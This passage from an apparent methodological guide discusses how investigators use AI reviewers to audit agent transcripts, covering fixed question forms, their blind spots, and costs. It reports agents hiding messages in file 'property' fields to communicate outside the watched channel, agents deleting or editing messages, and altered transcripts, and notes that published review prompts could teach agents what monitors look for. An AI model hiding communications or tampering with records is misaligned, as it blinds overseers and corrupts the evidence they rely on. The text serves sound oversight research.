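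They also need the exact prompts, to check for questions that suggest an answer, and the version of each reviewer. A company can publish all of this even when the transcripts are confidential. Published prompts could end up in training data, and future agents could learn what reviewers look for, so the investigator can keep a few questions private for later reviews and disclose that they exist.

### What a fixed form can miss

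A reviewer with a fixed list of questions may overlook anything the list's writers didn't think of. This happened in the Hugging Face investigation, even though its questions were broad. In one sweep, the investigators looked for agents communicating outside the main message board, but missed a method in which agents hid messages in the "property" fields of stored files. They learned of it from a different sweep, about agents trying to delete or edit messages.

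Investigators can reduce the problem by leaving room on the form for unlisted findings and by revising the form. Ezell and colleagues want reporters to be able to name causes missing from the standard list. Wu and colleagues check their evaluation runs against 13 items, the last of which covers any irregular behaviour not covered by the others. After each batch, they also read runs and add rules for new kinds of failure, which takes about one person-day. Wijk and colleagues added four sweeps during their third visit, including the one that uncovered most of the altered transcripts.

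When investigators add a question, they should apply it to every transcript, including those already reviewed, and record when they added it. Readers can then distinguish questions set in advance from those that the evidence prompted. Investigators can also ask reviewers to report anything unusual, but they should treat the answers as leads to check, since many of the claims Sol made when asked this proved unfounded.

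Even so, somebody has to notice a new problem before anyone can add a question about it. Reading random unflagged transcripts helps people find problems that no reviewer was looking for, as well as estimate omissions.

### Costs

Using three reviewers, two framings, transcripts with and without reasoning, and three repeats requires 36 readings per question, or 36 million tokens for a million-token transcript. The Hugging Face investigators spent roughly $300 per transcript without making most of these comparisons. In UserSWE, the Reviewer typically cost 30 to 48 yuan (about $4 to $7) per task, adding roughly 40 to 95 percent to the Judge's cost.

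People's time is often the tighter limit. At fifteen minutes each, checking 60 findings and 60 unflagged sections takes 30 hours, and passages that need a lot of context will take longer.

Few incidents justify the full procedure. An investigator can ask one neutral question about every transcript and reserve the 36 readings for verdicts that affect a decision, such as whether to correct a label or withdraw the agent from use. If the budget is still too small, the investigator should first cut extra repeats with the same reviewer, because they leave its bias unchanged. The random sample of unflagged material should be the last thing cut, since most of the other steps cover only what the reviewers have already found.
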